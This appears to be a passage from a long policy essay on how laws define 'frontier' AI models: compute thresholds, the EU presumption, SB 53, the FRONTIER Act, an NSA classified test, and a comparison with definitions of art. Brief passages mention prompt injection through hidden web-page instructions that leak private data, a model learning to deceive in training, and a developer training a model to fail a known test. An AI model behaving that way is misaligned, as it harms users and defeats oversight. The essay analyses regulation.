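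The loss of the distillation clause probably matters more now than the loss of the cost floor. Few companies can yet perform 10^26 operations for much less than $100 million, while developers already have commercial reasons to distil their largest models. The cost floor would have mattered more each year as prices fell. Without it, New York will have to cover a growing number of cheaply trained models or amend the Act again.

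The distillation clause directly addressed a kind of model that a compute threshold misses, but it had its own problems. A small model for mobile phones may be distilled from a frontier model and still be harmless, so such a clause needs a minimum size or cost for the student model. Officials also have to find out which teacher model a developer used, and they may not be able to tell from the finished student.

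### How the European presumption works

The European Union handles both kinds of error differently. It sets a general condition, attaches a numerical threshold to it, and lets developers and officials argue over whether particular models qualify.

1. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The evaluation should use appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. This condition does not mention compute, so a model trained with very little could meet it.
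2. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has these capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission, which does not have to test the model first.
3. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If it succeeds, the model does not count as having systemic risk.
4. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in step 1. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.
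5. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again.

Annex XIII has seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the computation used for training, benchmark results, and the number of users. A model's reach can count if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. According to the European Commission's guidance, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. No single criterion is necessary, and Annex XIII does not specify which combinations are sufficient, so the Commission has to decide case by case.

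The European rule can classify both of the 2026 models correctly. The capable model took 4 × 10^25 operations, so the presumption covers it. The weak model, which used more compute, is also covered at first, but its developer can rebut the presumption. If a third developer matched the leading models with only 5 × 10^24 operations, the presumption would not apply, but the model would still meet the general condition, and the Commission could designate it.

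The system is probably better at removing models that the presumption wrongly covers than at finding models it misses. A developer whose model is wrongly covered knows about the mistake, has the evidence and wants the duties lifted. A developer whose model is missed may not want to point this out, so the Commission or the panel has to notice it.

Rebuttal should also get easier as a model ages, because the model is compared with the most advanced ones. Llama 3 405B and many other models above the threshold, for example, are far behind the leading models of late 2026. This corrects some of the over-inclusion that a fixed number causes, which helps a regulator who wants to track the frontier, but it is a weakness if the aim is to cover dangerous models.

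No successful rebuttal or designation appears to be public yet. The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Its first formal step, on 29 August, was to send requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety and security and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The 60-member scientific panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

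Outsiders may also find it hard to tell when a rebuttal has succeeded. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A model may be missing from the list because its developer's rebuttal succeeded or because the developer never notified the Commission.

### Lists of factors

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Their work, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommends choosing a threshold to fit the purpose of the rule. Lawmakers who want to prevent misuse might base the threshold on tests of dangerous abilities, while those worried about large-scale disruption might base it on how many people depend on a model.

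The report divides possible measures into properties of the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself and its impact after release. It also considers when each measure can be known, how hard it is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. On verification, it cites earlier AI policy in New York to warn that many companies may never comply if they alone decide whether a rule covers them. The table applies these criteria to the measures the report discusses most.

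| Measure | When a developer can know it | How hard it is to measure | Whether outsiders can verify it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly authoritative methods exist | Possibly, if they run or monitor the computing facilities |
| Results of risk evaluations | After development | It is unclear which evaluations to trust | Yes, by repeating the tests |
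| Impact after release | After release | Developers may lack the figures, especially for open-weight models | Yes, if somebody monitors the market |

No measure does well on every criterion. The report concludes that a rule should not use training compute alone, except perhaps as a first filter, and cites Annex XIII as an example of a more flexible approach. In invited comments on a draft, some people defended compute thresholds and others wanted a stronger rejection, but everyone who commented on the thresholds acknowledged significant flaws.

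California's legislature praised the report in the findings of SB 53 and then defined a frontier model by compute and breadth, with no test of capability or impact. The report's influence is clearer in the law's provisions for reviewing the definition, which include early determination, simplicity and external verification as criteria.

A list of factors also needs a rule for combining them, and the report does not propose one. Lawmakers can make the same list very broad or very narrow by changing how many factors a model must meet. For example, six yes-or-no factors have 2^6 = 64 possible combinations. If a model must meet at least one factor, 63 combinations qualify. If it must meet at least three, 42 qualify, and if it must meet all six, only one does.

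A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six factors: a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI-enabled products, more than 500 AI employees, and training with more than 10^26 operations. A separate condition is that the company develops or controls systems with frontier capabilities.

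Five of the six factors mostly reflect the size of the company's AI business. If a drafter only counted how many factors a company met, a rich developer of ordinary models could easily outscore a small developer of a dangerous one. The separate capability condition can exclude the rich developer, but it can't bring in the small one if that company meets too few factors.

### Who can change a definition

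Even a well-chosen combination can go out of date. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, defined by how many million theoretical operations they could perform per second. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes how ordinary commercial computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers be able to replace a metric altogether as well as change its threshold.

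The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a legal instrument that lets it amend details of an EU law without passing a new one. It can also add benchmarks and indicators. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes computing cheaper. The Commission cannot use this power to abandon high-impact capabilities as the general condition, but that condition is broad enough to stay in place when the ways of measuring it change.

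Only the California legislature can change the definition in SB 53. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology still advises the legislature each year on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the legislature doesn't have to follow the advice. The department must recommend aligning the definitions with any federal definition, as far as that fits the purposes of the Act.

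Federal agencies in the United States can usually change their own regulations, but slowly. An agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them and publishes a final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later. A White House office also reviews economically significant rules, which typically adds several months. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives estimates from several agencies that range from six months to more than four years. The average is 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration.

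These delays are long compared with the pace of AI progress. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, it grows eightfold in 1.5 years and 128-fold in 3.5 years. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers can match a given capability with about a fifth of the compute after 1.5 years and about a fiftieth after 3.5 years. A threshold that was sensible when an agency proposed it could be badly out of date by the time the rule took effect.

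An agency can move faster by skipping some or all of the usual steps for "good cause", for instance in an emergency. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. For decades the government also used this exception to set weekly limits on sales of some farm products, because nobody could predict the weather and the market a month ahead. Congress can also set a deadline or shorten the procedure. Small changes to a definition may take less time even without these shortcuts.

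An agency could also base its definition on a technical standard or a capability index, but the definition would not update automatically because, according to Van Arsdale and Frazier, a federal regulation must specify a particular version. Congress can adopt future versions in a statute, as it did when it defined "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia. Adopting future versions of an index would save time, but whoever maintained the index could then change which companies had legal duties.

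Some people oppose definitions that are easy to change. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes an early analysis of the FRONTIER Act that called the bill awful because the regulator could move its thresholds. A company can plan around a fixed number, even an arbitrary one. If an agency can change the number, the company also has to predict those changes, and may suspect that officials will use the power against particular developers.

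So far, legislators have changed the conditions in these definitions more often than regulators have changed the compute thresholds. California replaced SB 1047's performance condition with a cost floor before the governor vetoed the bill, and New York deleted two clauses from the RAISE Act. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a provisional threshold that the Commerce Department was supposed to replace, but the order lasted only about 15 months. In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation still gave the European threshold as 10^25 and California's as 10^26, the original figures in both laws.

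### Thresholds that move without an amendment

A legislature could avoid some of these delays by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run of the day. For example, a rule might cover every model trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. If the largest run used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. If a company then trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 without a vote or a rulemaking.

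Such a rule suits a regulator who wants to cover only a small group of models at the frontier as it moves. It would leave out most of the models that Epoch AI expects to exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, since few of them will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. It is much less suitable for a regulator concerned with danger, because an old dangerous model would no longer be covered once someone built a much larger one.

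A relative threshold also doesn't solve the problem of better algorithms. If another developer's largest run used 10^27 operations and the threshold were a tenth of that, the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 would still fall below it. If one company then used 10^28 operations on an experiment and learned little, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and exclude every model at or below that amount, even though no other model had overtaken them.

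Companies would also need to know the size of the largest training run, which its developer may keep secret. If coverage depended on a rival's plans, a start-up could not tell before training whether the law would apply to its model. An official could collect the figures confidentially and announce a threshold once a year. Developers could then plan around a fixed number, though it might be several times too low by the end of the year.

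Capability can serve as a moving standard too. Van Arsdale and Frazier compare a relative definition of frontier AI to the approval of generic drugs, which get a less rigorous review if the manufacturer shows that they are similar enough to an approved drug. By analogy, a developer might face lighter duties if its model resembled one that regulators had already examined. The class of unfamiliar models would move forward as regulators became familiar with more of them. But somebody would have to decide how similar a model must be, and two models with nearly the same benchmark scores may still differ in a dangerous ability that nobody tested.

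### Legal limits on delegating the task

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop a "dynamic definition" based on dangerous capabilities, along with a process for updating it. American courts have recently made this kind of delegation riskier, and the risk depends largely on how clearly Congress words it.

Until the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a rule called *Chevron* deference. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy defined the term as motors from a quarter of a horsepower to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were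 not small. A court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was better, unless Congress had given the department authority to define the term.

A federal law modelled on SB 1047's May 2024 version could run into the same problem. Somebody would have to decide each year how much compute would match the performance of a large 2024 model. If the statute did not expressly give that job to an agency, companies could challenge the agency's figure. Congress can prevent such disputes with explicit wording. The federal law on pesticides, for example, defines "pest" to include any organism that the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one.

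Explicit authority can still be too narrow. If Congress let an agency change only the compute figure, as SB 1047 would have done, the agency could not switch to a capability threshold when compute stopped being a good proxy. Congress could grant broader power, but then two other doctrines might apply.

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand over its power to make laws. The doctrine is a weak constraint now. A statute only has to contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued for a stricter rule under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would fill in details. If the Court adopted that rule, Congress might have to specify in much more detail which models a statute covers.

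The major questions doctrine may be a more immediate obstacle. Courts will not read a statute as giving an agency power over a matter of great economic or political significance unless Congress has clearly authorised it. Suppose Congress created a licensing scheme for frontier models and told an agency to define and regularly update the "technical conditions" for coverage. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability threshold to cover a new kind of system that reaches the frontier with very little compute. A court might accept this as an update that Congress asked for, but it might also decide that Congress never clearly authorised licensing based on a less objective test.

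## Defining the class by developer, by official decision or by use

A law can cover a model based on who built it, whether an official has selected it, or how people use it. These rules avoid some of the errors of a compute threshold but introduce others.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, argues that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research counts if its stated or foreseeable aim is a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and adapt or reason at least as well as people typically do. The wording does not mention training compute.

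One argument for this rule is that the leading companies change more slowly than the leading models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. A compute threshold at that level would have missed it, but OpenAI was a large developer regardless of the model's size. The Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations are a stronger example. The sample wording covers Anthropic, which spends far more than $1 billion a year on research, without anyone having to work out how much compute went into each model.

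Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that much of the danger lies outside any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such information. They compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as firms because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. By contrast, regulators approve drugs one at a time, since a drugmaker's later actions rarely make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous.

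Regulating the company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. California requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, so someone has to decide when fine-tuning is substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities found in its models. It would also report any major decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

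### Revenue and spending tests in California and Congress

SB 53 gives company size a smaller role. Its $500 million revenue test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates, and applies only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. The test can therefore only reduce the number of companies with the heavier duties, since high revenue alone doesn't bring a company in. A large developer's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models.

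According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to opponents, and also gave developers below the new threshold a less demanding transparency report. A company with $300 million in revenue and a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train would have been a large developer under the earlier figure. Now it has to publish the less demanding report and disclose critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

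The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, adds a spending test and a third tier. The table combines the bill's definitions with the duties listed in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
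| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, reports on catastrophic risk, including from in-house use |
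| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

The revenue and spending figures are totals for the past 36 months. The $1 billion therefore averages about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample, and the $50 million averages about $17 million a year. Developers have to recalculate both totals on the first day of every month. In California, a company whose sales rise sharply in January does not become a large developer until the following year.

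Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require covered companies to be able to shut their models down. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the bill counts only a model's past revenue, so every new product starts out uncovered, although in his words "Day one is the most dangerous day." Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording avoids this problem because it also counts planned spending.

The FRONTIER Act tells an Under Secretary of Commerce to set the compute, revenue and spending thresholds so that they include the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the others. However, the Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds. If better algorithms made 5 × 10^25 operations enough to train a dangerous model, the Under Secretary would have to take that progress into account but could not lower the compute threshold. Because the regulator can use this power only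 to exempt companies, the early critic who feared movable thresholds had little to worry about.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Small and dangerous, rich and harmless

The next table applies the rules to four imaginary companies. "In" means that the company has the duties of a large developer.

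| Company | Training compute of its largest model | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | California | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small company, dangerous model | 4 × 10^25 | $20 million | $80 million | Out | Out | Out |
| Laboratory with nothing to sell, dangerous model | 3 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | In | Out | Out |
| Rich company, harmless model | 3 × 10^25 | $40 billion | $2 billion | In | Out | Out |
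| Rich company, larger harmless model | 2 × 10^26 | $40 billion | $2 billion | In | In | In |

A laboratory with no customers could build the most capable model in the world and still have only the basic duties in California and under the FRONTIER Act, because it would have no revenue. Anthropic's proposal would cover such a laboratory because it applies to developers with either high revenue or high spending.

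All three rules leave out the small company, although Europe's presumption would cover it if its model is general-purpose. If 4 × 10^25 operations cost about $22 million, a company could do more than 40 training runs of that size in a year without reaching the $1 billion spending threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply to this objection that even if dangerous abilities spread to developers far behind the frontier, the most advanced developers would still pose risks of their own, so regulating them would remain necessary. They admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. They mention a separate rule for smaller companies, if there are few enough of them, and restrictions on possessing powerful models, which they fear would threaten personal liberty. They are more confident about investing heavily in defences. In a footnote, they also consider covering any developer whose model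 clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities. That would cover the small company, but it would also reintroduce the capability test that a rule about companies was supposed to replace.

Their reply is good enough for a law that targets the most advanced models at any given time, since small companies rarely develop them, but if the law targets danger, they have conceded the counterexample.

A rich company with a harmless model is less of a problem for Ball and Ramakrishnan, because they think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to find out how large the risks are. A company that spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose AI may build something dangerous next year even if its current model is mediocre, and it can easily afford to write reports. This is a better argument for disclosure than for expensive duties such as continuous inspection. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave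 open which duties the law should impose.

A developer could also try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a split to be obvious in so small an industry, and note that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates, but defines them as companies linked by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court would probably reject that reading, and the drafters could easily fix the wording.

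### The classified test in Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 leaves the definition to officials. Its text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires federal agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. Read strictly, this lets the Director choose the threshold and does not specify who applies it to each model, though most commentators assume that the NSA does that too.

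The order itself does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. It does not require officials to publish the benchmark, the threshold or a list of covered models. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies, but the order provides no way to appeal the answer and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer might still find grounds to sue under another law.

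Coverage has few formal consequences. The developer of a covered model can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the relevant section of the order cannot be used as authority for mandatory licensing. But developers cannot opt out of the label. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complaining that the NSA applies it through a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

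The administration finished a more detailed framework in August. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source in another Axios article (also titled *Scoop*, 2026) summed up the definition as "you know what I mean". The same article reports that companies could read the final version at a meeting but could not copy or photograph it.

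If those reports are accurate, the framework and the order define the class differently. The order mentions only cyber capabilities and does not distinguish between open and closed models. The framework covers only closed-source models and refers to national security risks, which could include help with biological weapons.

No list of covered models appears to be public. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part. The best-known government interventions came before the framework was finished. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI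 limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that officials had approved a broad release.

These episodes show that officials can single out a model quickly, without waiting for an amended definition, but that their choice can be hard to understand. CyberScoop found it unclear why the administration singled out Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the reports it relied on described abilities that older commercial models, open models and Chinese models already had.

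A classified test of hacking ability should be better than a compute threshold at identifying a model that hacks expertly but took only 4 × 10^25 operations to train. Because the order does not require a broad data set or general output, it could also cover a program that can only hack. But if officials follow the order's wording, they will miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but can help someone make a biological weapon.

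The framework, as Axios describes it, excludes open models even when they are as capable as the models it covers. If two companies built equally capable models, and one planned to sell access while the other planned to publish the weights, the framework would cover only the first. A compute threshold would treat both alike. The administration may have had practical reasons for the exclusion, since foreign developers have little reason to join a voluntary American programme. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. But this doesn't explain why the framework should leave out American open models.

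Outsiders can't find out how often the classified test is wrong, because they don't know its conditions or which models it covers. They may also be losing another source of evidence. In June, *CAISI Letter* (Sen. Budd's office, 2026) cited reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

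Official decisions can be more open than this. The European Commission has to list the models it designates, and their developers can ask for a reassessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to state the basis for doing so. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

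Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, from November, would keep the NSA as the reviewer but make the review mandatory for covered models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the review would also cover chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

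### Counting users

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can become a "very large online platform" with extra duties. A law on AI could use a similar user threshold.

A rule based on use would cover a modest chatbot that took 10^24 operations to train and now handles email and payments for 100 million people. No compute threshold for frontier models would cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how somebody could hide instructions in a web page to trick such a chatbot into revealing private data, and how the same trick might affect millions of users at once. The harm would come from how widely people use the model, even if the model had no dangerous expertise.

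But the number of users is a poor measure of most of the catastrophic risks in the state laws. A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs a capable model, whether or not it is popular. The unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face had no public users. A user threshold would also exclude every new model on its first day and might include a popular photo editor. It suits a law about dependence on AI much better than one about weapons or loss of control.

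A law can also define the AI systems it covers by their use. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. Unlike a compute threshold, it would have covered a small program that unfairly rejects loan applications. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definition of a decision was so broad that an employer might have had to assess the social media algorithm that chose who saw its job advertisement. Their example is a small business, which the bill seems to have exempted, but the argument also applies to larger employers. They also point out that a rule about use applies too late to address a model that learns to deceive people during training.

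### Systems, in-house use and computation spent on answering

Companies increasingly combine several models with software tools, and a law could cover the whole system. This would help with a pair of models that are dangerous only together, and with a system of hundreds of small models that divide up a task. Adding up the training compute of the parts would not be enough to identify such systems. If a system runs 100 copies of one model that took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, the total is still 3 × 10^24, because the developer trained the model only once.

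A definition based on capability could cover the system as a whole, but someone would have to decide where the system ends. A bank that connects a model to its customer database and a hobbyist who gives a model a web browser have both built new systems. A law that covered everyone who combines a powerful model with tools would include thousands of harmless businesses, while one that covered only the original developer's systems would miss dangerous systems that customers assembled.

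A company can use a model in-house for months before releasing it, but the review in Executive Order 14409 takes place only shortly before release. According to Axios, officials encouraged companies to share models that were as close to release as possible. SB 53 requires companies to submit summaries of their in-house risk assessments, by default every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the legislature made the summaries confidential. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's in-house use.

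California's law and the FRONTIER Act attach duties to in-house use, but only for models that exceed 10^26 operations of training compute. A rule could instead define the class by use, covering any model from the day its developer starts using it for AI research, whatever its training compute. That would include an efficient unreleased model that helps to design its successor. It would also include the ordinary coding assistants that start-ups use, unless the drafters added a test of how much the model contributes to the research, which would be hard to measure.

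A law could also count the computation a model uses to answer, but a yearly total would mostly measure popularity. A model with 400 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so it reaches 10^26 operations after generating 125 trillion tokens. A customer-service bot that generates a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in about four months. A hacker who used a billion tokens to break into one company would need only 8 × 10^20 operations.

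A limit per task would track the danger more closely. A limit of 10^20 operations would cover the hacker's task, but also a publisher's project to translate a thousand novels. The hacker could evade the limit by dividing the work into smaller tasks, and whoever enforced it would have to watch what customers were doing.

The distinction between training and answering may also disappear if models learn continuously while people use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what "training compute" should mean in that case. Counting every operation would eventually put almost any widely used model above 10^26 operations, but if only the original training counted, a model could learn a dangerous skill from its users and remain below the threshold.

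## What the debate about art shows about legal thresholds

Regulators have tried or considered defining frontier models by what they can do, by official decision, by comparison with rivals and by lists of factors. Philosophers had already tried much the same strategies on art. Nobody appears to have compared the two debates before. Ashrafian's *Artificial Intelligence as Art* comes closest, applying theories of art to artificial general intelligence and machine consciousness, but it does not discuss legal thresholds. One suggestion in the paper is that an institution could designate which machines count as conscious, though its members' biases would affect the result. The comparison below is based on the structure of the definitions, since there is no sign that the drafters of these laws had art in mind.

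### Five pairs

| Way of defining frontier models | Theory of art with a similar structure | What decides membership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | Functional (Beardsley, Zangwill) | What the thing does or is for |
| Official designation | Institutional (Dickie) | Whether somebody with authority has given it the status |
| Comparison with the current leaders | Historical (Levinson) | How it relates to other members of the class |
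| List of factors | Cluster (Gaut) | Whether it has enough features from a list, none of them required |
| Either-or rule | Disjunctive (Stecker, Stephen Davies) | Whether it meets any one of several conditions |

The usual counterexample to functional definitions of art is Duchamp's *Fountain*, which is art without an aesthetic function. A capability threshold meant to identify dangerous models avoids this problem, because a model that can do nothing dangerous is not one it is meant to cover. But the objection that functional definitions include too much also applies to capability thresholds. Under Zangwill's theory, some cake decorations count as art. Similarly, Schuett points out that industrial robots and vending machines can both physically manipulate their surroundings, although their risks are very different. Schuett proposes combining what a system can do with how it is made and what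 people use it for.

Comparing models with the current leaders avoids the historical theory's worst problem, explaining what made the first artworks art. The best model always matches itself, so the class always has a first member. The comparison also handles the objection based on Currie's Martians, because officials could test a model built in complete isolation against the leaders like any other.

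But the comparison is loose, because a work's descent is permanent, while a model can lose its lead. A Cézanne is still art after Picasso. *The Artworld* (Danto 1964) describes the closest parallel in painting. When an artist makes a new feature relevant to art, every earlier painting can at once be described as lacking it. Those paintings remain art, whereas a new leading model can push older ones out of the frontier class.

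New York's original RAISE Act contained a much closer counterpart to Levinson's definition. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. Levinson's definition likewise starts with some members and adds the rest by their relation to those. Critics faulted Levinson for simply stipulating the starting members, but a legislature is entitled to do that.

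The law firms' summaries differ on how many generations of distilled models the clause covered. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as covering any model distilled from "a frontier model". Read literally, that makes each distilled model a frontier model, along with any model distilled from it, and so on indefinitely. On Skadden's wording, the clause seems to cover only the first generation. The Act also defined distillation as training a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities", which would have excluded most trivial descendants. Levinson's definition of art has no such requirement, so it includes the child's drawing on the fridge.

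Critics of Gaut's cluster account said that it was really a long disjunctive definition. That objection is awkward for a philosopher who thinks art has no definition, but not for a legislature trying to write one. Both, however, have to explain why some features are on their list and others are not. Meskin's example was being expensive, which is not on Gaut's list. The proposed Californian ballot initiative uses something close to it, since five of its six factors mostly measure the size of a company's AI business. Drafters can answer Meskin's question more easily than cluster theorists can, by explaining how each factor serves the law's purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, anyone who considers such a list incomplete also needs a principle for extending it. The European Commission will need one if it adds to the criteria in Annex XIII.

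The alternative criteria in a legal definition need only share a purpose. Beardsley joked about definitions that join criteria with "or" by inventing the "flamp", which is either a flower or a lamp. President Biden's 2023 order is a bit similar, since it set one threshold for models in general and a much lower one for models trained on biological data, but it included both because of concern about serious harm.

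### Wollheim's dilemma and the classified test

Under Executive Order 14409, the Director of the National Security Agency determines the threshold for a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of hacking ability. Wollheim's dilemma about the artworld also applies to this definition. If officials have good reasons for covering a model, such as a high score on a sound test, those reasons already show that it is dangerous, and the order could have stated them instead of leaving the decision to officials. If they have no good reasons, the label is arbitrary.

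The charge that conferring a status adds nothing to the reasons for conferring it is weaker in law than in art. A model has no legal status until somebody confers it, although it can be dangerous before anybody says so, just as Aloïse Corbaz's drawings seem to have been art before anyone exhibited them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cocktail party in Paris that gets so out of hand that it causes more casualties than the Battle of Austerlitz. Everyone might agree that it was a party and be wrong, because it was a battle. Officials can be wrong about danger in the same way. Being a covered frontier model is more like being an alderman. The official decision settles the matter on a definite date, which the reasons alone could not do, even if two competent testers would have read the results differently.

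The charge of arbitrariness is more serious in law than in art. A museum that exhibits a paint-dipped tie for no reason wastes some visitors' time, but if officials apply a law to a model for no reason, its developer may come under pressure to delay a release while a rival with a similar model does not.

Secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders can't tell a well-founded designation from an arbitrary one. A curator usually has to persuade colleagues, and anyone can go and look at the tie. The government has a reason to keep the test's contents secret, since a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them, but that doesn't justify hiding what the test is for. Officials could announce that the designation covers any model able to break into well-defended networks without human help, and still keep the test tasks classified.

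Some historical definitions of art also rely on the verdicts of experts and face a similar dilemma. The encyclopedia attributes to Graham McFee the reply that experts can create a new category of art, and with it new reasons for counting something as art. Their verdict is then enough to make something art, but they still have reasons for it. This reply is a bad model for regulation, because officials would be inventing the standard as they applied it and developers could not have known it beforehand.

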